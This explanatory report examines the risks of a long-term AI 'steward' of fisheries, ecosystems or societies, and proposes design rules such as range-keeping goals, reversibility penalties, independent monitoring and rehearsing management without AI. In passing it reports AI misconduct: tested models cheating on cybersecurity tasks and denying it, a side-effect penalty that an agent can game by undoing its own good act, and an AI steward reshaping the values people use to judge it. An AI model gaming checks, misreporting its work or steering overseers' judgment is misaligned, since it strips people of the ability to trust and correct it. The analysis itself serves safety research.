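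Suppose ten farmers can choose among ten varieties of a crop. The best variety yields 10 tonnes a farm and the others yield 9. Each of the ten fails completely in one year out of 20, independently of the rest.

| What the farmers plant | Average harvest per farm | How often at least half the farms fail together |
|---|---|---|
| All plant the best variety | 9.5 tonnes | Once in 20 years |
| Each plants a different variety | About 8.6 tonnes | Less than once in 10,000 years |

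A steward that maximizes the average harvest will recommend the single best variety. It may also have no evidence of the danger, since there is a 36 per cent chance that the variety will not fail at all in 20 years of records. (Real varieties suffer from the same droughts, so diversity would protect the farmers less than this.)

The assessment is better read as a plausible warning than as a finding. It combines a literature review with six interviews, two for each of three industries. Schön and colleagues say the interviews illustrate their ideas but don't show how common the effects are. They also acknowledge that nobody has quantified large-scale disruption of ecosystems by AI. AI also does not have to reduce diversity. An AI steward whose instructions gave enough weight to avoiding total failure would recommend several varieties, and could work out a good mixture with fewer resources than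 a ministry would need.

The case that people would come to depend on an AI steward is stronger. Schön and colleagues describe a loop in which officials bring in AI to manage something local, such as a fish stock. People then stop using and passing on what they know about the fish, and eventually they can't manage without the AI. An expert on food security told them that farmers might similarly forget traditional techniques.

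*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to whole societies. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well because people vote and choose what to buy, and because neither an economy nor a government could function without human work. In the United States, payments for labour make up about 60 per cent of GDP and consumer spending about 70 per cent, so firms need people as both workers and customers.

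If AI did most of the work, people would lose much of their income, and with it their influence over what firms produce. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to represent its citizens. Even the cruellest governments of the past needed human labour, and Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence eventually brought down systems that failed to meet basic needs. A government that could run on AI would not be constrained by a need for human labour.

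They also expect dependence to begin before AI can do the work. Few people will spend years learning a skill they expect to become worthless, and firms will be reluctant to train them. Similarly, a town that builds behind a levee is counting on the levee to hold.

This account has no single steward. Competition drives the change, because firms that keep people in charge lose business to firms that don't. Refusing to appoint an AI steward would therefore not prevent it. The argument doesn't rely on natural variation, so it supports only the claim about dependence. It is also mostly a prediction, and Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of the US economy had been remarkably stable for over a century.

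### How success could hide decline

Holling and Meffe expected successful agencies to cut back on research and monitoring. AI should make monitoring cheaper, and software can keep checking a fishery just as often when it seems fine. In the one-equation fishery model, a program that checked the stock every year could have given warning decades before the collapse.

But people would have to be able to believe the steward's reports. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). Hacking tests are very different from managing a fishery, and some newer models rarely cheat in Gray Swan's tests. But a low rate of cheating does not show that a model will admit it when it does cheat.

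A steward could also meet a standard that it had helped to change, as Canada did when it lowered the limit for northern cod. Canada published that change, but Großmann describes a subtler version, "performative target shift", in which AI influences the values that people later use to judge it. People who have let an AI make their decisions for twenty years may mind doing so less than they would have at the start. People also change their values for good reasons, so this wouldn't prove that anything had gone wrong. But their approval would no longer be independent evidence that the steward was doing well.

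Economic figures could be misleading too. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that an economy might seem to thrive while a shrinking share of its activity served people. Suppose household consumption makes up 70 per cent of an economy and grows by 1 per cent a year, while the whole economy grows by 5 per cent. After 20 years the economy is more than two and a half times as large and households consume 22 per cent more, so most reports would show improvement. But the households' share has fallen from 70 to 32 per cent, and they may have lost much of their influence over what the economy produces as a result.

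### Do longer and tighter control lead to larger failures?

The length of control matters for a different reason than its tightness. A long period of success gives people time to forget skills, move into risky places and close down alternatives. If the steward then fails, they lose more, even if the forest or economy it managed is no more fragile than before. This is called the levee effect, and there is good evidence for it.

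The case against tight control is much weaker. Southern bluefin tuna recovered while countries followed a strict harvest rule, and New Brunswick's early intervention against budworm has worked so far. Cox pointed out that looser control may do no better.

So the ecological record supports a narrower conclusion than the original argument. The longer a steward succeeds, the more harm its failure would do, but failure does not necessarily become more likely. An AI steward could still be the better choice if it failed much less often than a human agency. Suppose a human agency fails in one year out of 100 and an AI steward in one year out of 1,000. The AI is safer until its failure would do ten times as much harm as the agency's. If dependence increases the potential harm by 5 per cent a year, that takes about 47 years.

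People would also find it hard to learn the steward's failure rate. Fifty years without a failure are 95 per cent likely if the annual rate is one in 1,000, but still 61 per cent likely if it is one in 100. By the time the record was long enough to be convincing, people might depend on the steward too heavily to act on what they had learned.

### When AI is the system that needs governing

In the argument so far, AI is the manager and a society or ecosystem is the complex system. Kolt and colleagues reverse these roles. They treat AI, together with the companies and networks around it, as the complex system, and human regulators as its managers.

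They point out that AI models can gain new abilities suddenly, and that many products depend on the same few models, so a single flaw can cause trouble in many products at once. Even one neural network has a huge number of parts that adjust to each other during training. But developers can copy a network, restore an earlier version and repeat a test thousands of times, none of which a forester can do with a forest.

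Advice for one kind of system can be nearly the opposite of advice for another, so it matters which system a lesson is about. Holling and Meffe's Golden Rule implies that a steward should let some small disturbances run their course. Kolt and colleagues want AI regulators to act early and on a large scale, before the evidence is complete. They argue that the losses from waiting can compound, while the losses from acting early usually accumulate without compounding. Suppose a flaw spreads between AI systems and the number affected doubles every week. A regulator who waits ten weeks for better evidence will face about 1,000 affected systems instead of one.

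Both pieces of advice can be right, depending on whether a disturbance dies out or spreads. Clark and colleagues drew the same distinction for budworm with their ratio R. Tolerating a small failure makes sense if it will die out on its own, especially if people can learn from it, but not if it is growing. Critics of precautionary rules complain that the rules sacrifice the benefits of new technology, and that complaint has more force when a flaw would not spread.

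Kolt and colleagues also recommend adaptive governance, meaning rules that regulators keep revising as they learn. They draw partly on the principles of adaptive management, but the ecological record is discouraging, since few attempts at adaptive management led to large experiments. Kolt and colleagues list a 2023 US executive order on AI as one flexible framework, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The revocation shows that a government can change a rule quickly, but it isn't evidence that the government learned anything from the rule.

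An AI steward would combine the two problems, because the society it managed would include many other AI systems. Großmann argues that AI systems that each behave as intended can still produce bad results together, and some of the experiments with groups of agents suggest the same. So assurances about the steward alone would not be enough.

### How a society differs from a fishery

People, unlike fish, can respond to a quota before it takes effect, or even to a rumour of one. If a steward announced that it would close a fishery next spring, crews would catch all they could before then. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) uses the example of a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe that a bank will fail make it fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, people could bring down a steward that was working well by abandoning it because they expected others to do so.

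Jedlička criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing feedback that worsens people's loss of influence but none that would slow it. Jedlička argues that people would notice what was happening, disagree about it and organise against it. If so, a society can detect and slow the harm in ways a forest cannot.

However, the brake may weaken as AI spreads. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues mainly worry that nobody will need them. Jedlička also includes lock-in among the forces that will shape how societies respond. He uses historical comparisons to suggest possibilities rather than firm predictions.

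The two accounts also differ about timing. In the ecological cases, trouble came after calm early years. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could itself cause a sudden social upheaval, perhaps before the AI exists. A steward might then face its hardest test before it had any record of success.

People also have a right to a say in how they are governed. When a manager restores a fish stock, it makes sense to ask only whether the method worked, but a government that made its citizens healthier and richer against their will would still have wronged them. Earlier critics of central planning valued local objections mainly as information that planners lacked, but an objection can deserve respect even if the steward learns nothing new from it.

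It is also unclear what a steward of a society should aim for. Großmann points out that people's values conflict and change over time. One proposal is to give AI principles that people have chosen through a fair process, instead of trying to find the correct values. Großmann considers this more plausible, but notes that people would then have to agree on what makes a process fair.

Resilience is not always desirable. Grassland that mesquite has taken over is resilient, which is why ranchers dislike it. Slavery and hereditary rule survived wars, famines and revolts for centuries, and a steward that aimed to help a society absorb shocks might have helped to preserve them. Kulveit and colleagues say they are not arguing that today's institutions are just. People who want to reform a society may be trying to push it over a threshold, and may hope for hysteresis so that the old system doesn't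 return when the pressure for reform eases. A steward therefore needs a way to tell dangerous disturbances from justified ones, which ecology can't provide.

The most worrying difference is that there is only one biosphere. When the northern cod fishery closed, the rest of Canada could support the fishers and people could buy fish from elsewhere. If the biosphere failed, no one outside it could help. There are many societies, so they can try different policies and compare the results, but this advantage would shrink if they all relied on the same AI model.

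There is only one biosphere, which also limits how much better models can help. An AI could learn a great deal about one fish stock from the histories of hundreds of others, including many that collapsed. But it would have only one history of the whole biosphere to learn from, and no AI has been in charge at any point in that history.

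## Rules proposed for a long-horizon AI steward, and their costs

The three explanations of why ecosystem management failed suggest seven rules for an AI steward. Researchers have built versions of some of these rules into small AI systems. The others are mostly inferences from ecology, and nobody has tested them on an AI that manages anything for decades.

| Rule | Explanation that supports it most | Testing in AI so far |
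|---|---|---|
| Keep the system within a range | Lost variation | Algorithms and small simulations |
| Give each goal a value that levels off | Central simplification | Algorithms and small simulations |
| Limit side effects and prefer reversible actions | Poor measurement and politics | Small simulations |
| Have someone else do the measuring | Poor measurement and politics | None for stewardship |
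| Try policies in separate places first | Poor measurement and politics | None for stewardship |
| Divide authority among several stewards | Central simplification | Short games |
| Keep people able to manage without the AI | Lost variation, for its account of dependence | None |

### Keep the system within a range

A manager who only has to keep a lake between an upper and a lower limit can leave most of its variation alone, as Holling and Meffe advised, instead of cancelling every rise and fall to hold one exact level. The safe operating space simulations also support this, provided the swings within the limits are fast.

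*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) calls limits like these "invariant goals", conditions that a system must always satisfy, such as a positive bank balance. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) describes a penalty for an AI when its own condition, such as its energy supply, leaves a preferred range. The penalty does not apply to the condition of anything the AI manages.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) develops a method closer to what a steward would need. The user describes a set of acceptable outcomes instead of a reward to maximize. One example is buying ten apples or oranges in total for at most €1 each. At every step, the program works out which totals it can still reach and chooses actions that keep the expected total acceptable. If an action would push the total too high, the program balances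 it with some chance of an action that pushes the other way. Many plans usually qualify, so the program can favour cautious ones, such as those that resemble what people already do.

Dima and colleagues proved that the program meets any achievable goal of this kind, but only on average. Suppose the acceptable range for a fish stock is 400 to 600 kilotonnes. A policy that leaves 1,000 kilotonnes half the time and none the other half averages 500, so it meets the goal. Designers can prevent this by also setting a maximum probability of collapse, which the method allows. But the program calculates that probability from a model, with no allowance for error in the model. In the one-equation fishery, a program with r set to 0.4 would have approved the quota of 90 that eventually destroyed the stock.

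Keeping a safety margin inside the range can require a fairly small sacrifice. With r at 0.4, keeping the stock near 600 instead of 500 reduces the yearly catch by 4 per cent, though keeping it near 750 reduces it by 25 per cent. It is harder to know where the limits of the range should be than to keep a margin within them.

An AI told to keep a quantity within a range can still behave in extreme ways if it tries to maximize its chance of keeping it there. It might ban all fishing to raise that chance from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent. An AI may also fail to respect a stated range. The language models that Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested had explicit targets and sometimes drifted far past them. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) provides small simulated worlds for testing whether agents can keep quantities within bounds while sharing resources.

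### Give each goal a value that levels off

Some goals have no natural upper limit. More income or more forest may always be better, so a steward can't keep them within a range. It can instead give each further gain less weight than the one before.

Suppose a steward has $10 million to divide between a fishery and a wetland, and people consider the fishery slightly more important. If each dollar is worth 1.1 points in the fishery and 1 point in the wetland, the steward gets the most points by giving the fishery everything. Now suppose the value is

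1.1 × ln(fishery budget) + 1 × ln(wetland budget)

The best division is then about $5.2 million for the fishery and $4.8 million for the wetland. A small difference in importance now leads to a small difference in spending.

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021) proposed related methods in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, starting from loss aversion, people's tendency to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. A maximin rule judges a plan only by the goal it serves worst, while a soft version gives that goal extra weight but still counts the others.

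German foresters gave up grazing, fodder and acorns for timber. A rule like this would have made that exchange look much worse, but only if planners had included goods such as acorns in their tables, because changing the shape of a value function has no effect on a goal they left out.

The rule can also waste effort on a hopeless goal. If warming has left a cod stock with little chance of recovery, restoring it may be the steward's worst-performing goal for decades. A steward that always favours the worst-performing goal would keep putting effort into the cod while other species that it could save declined. Many decisions, such as whether to build a dam, are also all or nothing and leave no room for compromise.

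### Limit side effects and prefer reversible actions

Ludwig and colleagues advised managers to prefer reversible actions because their knowledge would usually be wrong. AI researchers have tried to express this advice as a penalty. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) compares the situation after an action with the situation if the AI had done nothing:

penalty = average over all states s of max(0, R<sub>nothing</sub>(s) − R<sub>action</sub>(s))

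R measures how easily the AI could still reach state s. Smashing a vase puts every state with an intact vase out of reach, so the penalty is large. The penalty for moving the vase to another table is small or zero, because the AI can move it back.

The penalty's effect depends on what the outcome is compared with. In one test, the AI earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. Some versions of the penalty compare the outcome with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. Because the vase would have broken, the AI has a reason to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. A steward with this flaw might stop a beetle outbreak and then restart it. Versions that penalize only irreversible changes avoid the problem here, since taking the vase off the belt is reversible. Another version penalizes any change in what the AI can reach, including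 gains, which makes it harder for the AI to improve anything.

Nobody can list every possible state of a forest, so a steward would have to estimate which changes are reversible. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) trains a program to do this from examples. The program learns a score that rises with changes that rarely happen in reverse, and the method penalizes the AI for raising it. This seems likely to work for common kinds of damage, but a fishery that has never collapsed would provide no examples of collapse, the change that matters most.

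Economists have a separate argument for reversible actions, called option value. Fraser, Roberts and Brock, in *The economics of species extinction*, explain it with a landowner who drains a wetland and later learns that it was worth more than anyone thought. Suppose draining it is worth $100,000, while keeping it will turn out to be worth either $60,000 or $130,000, both equally likely. Keeping it is worth $95,000 on average, so draining looks slightly better today. But an owner who can learn the true value first will drain the wetland if keeping it is worth $60,000 and keep it if it is worth $130,000, for an average of $115,000. Waiting is therefore worth $15,000 more than draining now, minus whatever the delay costs.

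A strict preference for reversible actions would also rule out some excellent ones, such as eradicating a disease. It offers little protection against lock-in, because each step toward it may be reversible on its own. New Brunswick could have stopped spraying in any year, but if the two-equilibrium theory of the budworm is right, each year of spraying made stopping more dangerous, so doing nothing was no longer a safe default.

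### Decide how much the future counts

A steward can follow all these rules and still use up a resource if it cares too little about later years. In 1973 Colin Clark showed that even a fully informed sole owner of a fishery might find it most profitable to catch every fish. Economists had previously argued that such an owner would never fish the stock below its most productive level, however impatient the owner was.

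Suppose a fish population can grow by at most 3 per cent a year, while money in the bank earns 5 per cent. An owner who leaves $100 worth of fish in the water will have $103 worth next year, but an owner who sells them and banks the money will have $105. After 50 years, the fish would be worth $438 and the money $1,147. The fish are the worse investment, so the owner sells them all.

Munro and Sumaila (2015), in *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics*, give the general rule. When the cost of catching a fish doesn't depend on how many there are, the most profitable stock N satisfies

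r(1 − 2N/K) = δ

The left side is the extra yearly growth from leaving one more tonne in the water, and δ is the interest rate. With r at 3 per cent and K at 1,000 kilotonnes, an owner keeps about 333 kilotonnes at an interest rate of 1 per cent. At 5 per cent, no stock satisfies the equation because the left side never exceeds 3 per cent. The owner then catches the whole stock if even the last fish is profitable to catch.

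Fish usually become more expensive to catch as they become scarce, which gives the owner a reason to leave some. Struben's *Decision rules and assumptions in overexploitation of renewable resources* quotes Clark's stricter condition for certain extinction in this more general case. The interest rate must be more than twice the population's maximum growth rate, and catching the last fish must still be profitable. In this example, the five per cent interest rate is less than twice the three per cent growth rate, so the outcome would depend on prices and costs.

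Economists still disagree about how often this matters. *Economics of Overexploitation Revisited* examined four fisheries, including one for the slow-growing orange roughy, and found that profits over time were highest when the stock was above the level that gives the maximum sustainable yield. Clark and his colleagues disputed the general conclusion. Fraser and colleagues report that many researchers doubt overharvesting alone often causes extinction, because the last animals cost too much to find. But they cite research suggesting that rarity can raise an animal's price and encourage people to hunt the survivors.

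Cropper (1988) showed in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* that extinction can be the most profitable choice, even at a low interest rate, when a population is already close to the minimum size it needs to survive. Recovery takes so long that the owner earns more by selling what is left. In the same kind of model, a large starting stock can protect a population even at a high interest rate. A profit-maximizing steward would therefore be most dangerous to ecosystems that are already depleted.

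A program that maximizes a discounted reward is much more like Clark's owner than any company is. Struben objects that real people are less rational than that owner, which is a fair criticism of the theory as an account of fishing companies but applies less to such a program.

Such a program multiplies the value of each reward by a discount factor for every step it has to wait. A common choice is 0.99. Because 0.99<sup>69</sup> is almost exactly a half, the program gives half as much weight to a reward 69 steps away as to one now. How far ahead that is depends entirely on how often the program acts:

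| One step is | Weight of the future halves in | Equivalent yearly interest rate | Weight of a reward 50 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year | 69 years | 1% | 61% |
| A month | 5¾ years | 13% | 0.2% |
| A week | 16 months | 69% | Practically zero |
| A day | 69 days | About 3,800% | Practically zero |

An engineer might switch a steward from yearly to monthly decisions so that it could respond faster, without meaning to make it less patient. But if the discount factor stayed at 0.99 per decision, the equivalent annual interest rate would rise from 1 to 13 per cent. Struben modelled Clark's own example, the blue whale, with a maximum growth rate of about 10 per cent a year. In the simple case where costs don't rise, the switch would lead the steward to kill all the whales instead of keeping them.

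Designers can avoid this mistake by choosing a yearly discount factor and converting it to the steward's time step. A steward that acts daily needs a daily factor of about 0.99997 to match 0.99 a year. Designers could also remove discounting and give the steward a fixed term, but it would then have a reason to catch everything in the final year unless its objective also counted the fish left behind. The method of Dima and colleagues also has a fixed end, so its definition of an acceptable outcome would have to include a healthy final stock.

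A patient steward would require people today to give up income for people later, and its decisions would depend more on long-range forecasts, which are the least reliable. Another way to protect a species is to count it as valuable in itself, which Munro and Sumaila note can restrain a public manager even when catching the last fish is cheap. The steward's designers would still have to choose that value, and there is no agreed way to do so.

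### Have someone else do the measuring

The steward should not be the only source of information about its own performance. Canada's fisheries department ran the cod surveys, advised on the quotas and decided what the public heard about both. Under this rule, a separate body with a budget the steward can't cut would measure slow changes and quantities the steward isn't managing.

María Pérez-Ortiz makes a similar recommendation in *Position*, her June 2026 proposal for planet-centred AI. She wants governments to require independent verification and to monitor both whether an AI system performs its task and how people and ecosystems respond to it. One of her examples is self-driving cars, whose effect on emissions can't be judged from each car's efficiency alone. They cut emissions while driving by an average of 21 per cent, but they also make travel easier, so people travel more. Estimates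 of the increase range from 2 to 47 per cent, and an increase of about 27 per cent would cancel the saving. Over their whole life, including manufacturing, self-driving electric cars may emit about 8 per cent more than ordinary electric ones.

Slow changes are expensive to detect. Midway through its decline, the stock in the one-equation fishery was shrinking by 0.5 per cent a year. If each yearly survey is typically off by 10 per cent, it takes about 27 years of surveys before the estimated trend is twice its likely error. Halving the survey error shortens this to about 17 years, but usually requires about four times as many samples. Politicians will find it hard to keep paying for the surveys when every report shows nothing wrong.

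The outside body could also keep some of its measurements secret from the steward, so that the steward can't learn to do well on them without doing the work. But a steward with less information will make worse decisions. The arrangement could fail if the outside body analysed its data with the same AI model as the steward, because both might make the same mistake.

### Try policies in separate places first

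The steward would introduce each policy in a few randomly chosen places, compare them with similar places that kept the old policy, and expand the policy only if the results were good. Small trials limit the damage from a bad policy and help the steward adapt to local conditions, which Scott thought central planners neglected.

Pérez-Ortiz recommends comparing AI systems with simple rules, with other kinds of intervention and with no AI at all. She is more doubtful about learning by trial and error, because mistakes in the problems she considers may be permanent, so she suggests detailed simulations and advance risk analysis instead. Simulations are safer than experiments that push a system towards a threshold, but they can't reveal a threshold that nobody put in the model.

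Small trials will reveal policies that fail quickly and often, but they are much worse at revealing rare disasters. Suppose a policy raises the chance that a fishery collapses within ten years from 5 to 15 per cent. A steward would need to follow about 140 fisheries with the policy and 140 without it for the full ten years to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

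Trials are also unfair to some people. If the new policy works, people in the comparison areas will have gone without it for years, and if it fails, people in the trial areas will bear the losses. The trial and comparison areas are also not always separate, since poachers, for example, can move to the next park.

### Divide authority among several stewards

Ostrom's evidence that groups of users can manage shared resources suggests giving different regions different stewards. This would also let them try different approaches.

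As with crop varieties, several different stewards are unlikely to all fail at once. If each of ten regions has its own steward, with an independent 1 per cent chance of failing in any year, at least one steward will fail in about 10 per cent of years. A single steward for all ten regions, with the same chance of failing, would fail about once a century, but in every region at once. The average loss is the same, so dividing authority makes sense when the regions that are still working can help the one that isn't.

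Like Kolt and colleagues, Pérez-Ortiz warns about relying on the same models. Ten stewards from one company would therefore offer much less protection than they seem to. Truly different models would cost more to develop, and some would be worse than the best one.

Dima and colleagues suggest a measure that could show when one AI has too much control. They calculate how unpredictable the future could become if the AI acted as erratically as possible, whether through a malfunction or on purpose, and have the AI prefer situations where this number is low. The number would be high for a steward that controlled every dam on a river. Calculating it requires a good model of the river, and nobody has tried it on anything that large.

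Stewards that share a fish stock could end up racing each other to catch it. In experiments by Paliskara and colleagues, a single coordinator usually did better than a team of agents without a leader. It would be safer to give each steward its own stock, or to let any steward cut the catch from a shared stock but require all of them to agree before raising it. The second rule makes false alarms more common. If three stewards each independently order an unnecessary cut in 5 per cent of years, crews will face one in about 14 per cent of years.

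### Keep people able to manage without the AI

The levee effect is the best-supported reason to worry about a successful steward, and none of the other rules does much to address it. Pérez-Ortiz recommends deciding in advance which warning signs will lead people to modify an AI system, return to an earlier version or shut it down. But a shutdown plan is useful only if someone still knows how to do the steward's job.

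People could keep that knowledge by practising. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because overusing the autopilot could weaken their skills. A fishery could hand control to people for one year in ten, or for one district at a time. If people caught 20 per cent less than the AI in those years, the average catch would fall by 2 per cent. Managers could also compare the districts run by people with those run by the AI.

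The rule that people should rehearse running the fishery without the AI is an inference from ecology and ordinary safety practice, and nobody has tested it with an AI steward. Rehearsals could easily become a formality, because officials would be tempted to schedule them for good years and to let the AI help when things went badly. People would then learn to run a healthy fishery, but a real failure would probably leave them with a depleted one. Rehearsing during a bad year would teach them more, but would also put the fish and the crews' income at greater risk. Simulated emergencies could provide some of the missing practice.

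The loss from each rehearsal also grows if the AI improves while people don't. Once people caught only half as much as the AI, rehearsals would look wasteful, and the pressure to end them would be strong just when people depended on the AI most.

### Measure lock-in and the loss of alternatives

Pérez-Ortiz proposes tracking this kind of dependence directly. Her main example is an AI that plans patrols against poachers. The patrols may catch more poachers at first, which draws funding away from projects run with local communities. More surveillance can then make those communities less willing to help. If attacks on rangers increase, officials have a reason to ask for more patrols. An evaluation based on arrests would count much of this as success.

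She therefore also suggests asking how many different conservation strategies remain in use over time, how much the park depends on enforcement, and how hard it would be to change course. She acknowledges that many such qualities may be hard to measure and doesn't give formulas for them.

Ecologists measure species diversity by dividing 1 by the sum of the squared shares of each species, and the same formula could measure the diversity of strategies. If a park spends a quarter of its budget on each of four strategies, the result is 4. If patrols take 85 per cent and the other three get 5 per cent each, the result is about 1.4, even though the park still funds all four. A manager could inflate the result by listing one strategy under several names, so someone would have to judge whether the strategies were really different.

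Rehearsals could be used to measure lock-in. If people running the fishery lost 5 per cent of the catch in the first rehearsal and 30 per cent in the third, under similar conditions, they would have become more dependent on the steward. These figures would be expensive to collect but harder to fake than a written plan for taking back control.

Pérez-Ortiz also predicts, more broadly, that AI systems pursuing efficiency or narrow goals without considering their wider effects will destabilize complex systems more often than they stabilize them. This could be tested, and she says that it would count against her proposal if systems designed on her principles did no better. She reports no such comparison yet, and a fair one would have to run long enough for slow harm to appear.

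Her proposal is also partly an argument against having an AI steward at all. She thinks automated decisions are brittle where people disagree about goals and nobody understands the system well. She prefers to use AI only as an adviser, which would avoid some of the dangers of handing over control. But people could become dependent on the AI anyway if they stopped questioning its advice, so they would still need outside measurements and practice at managing without it.
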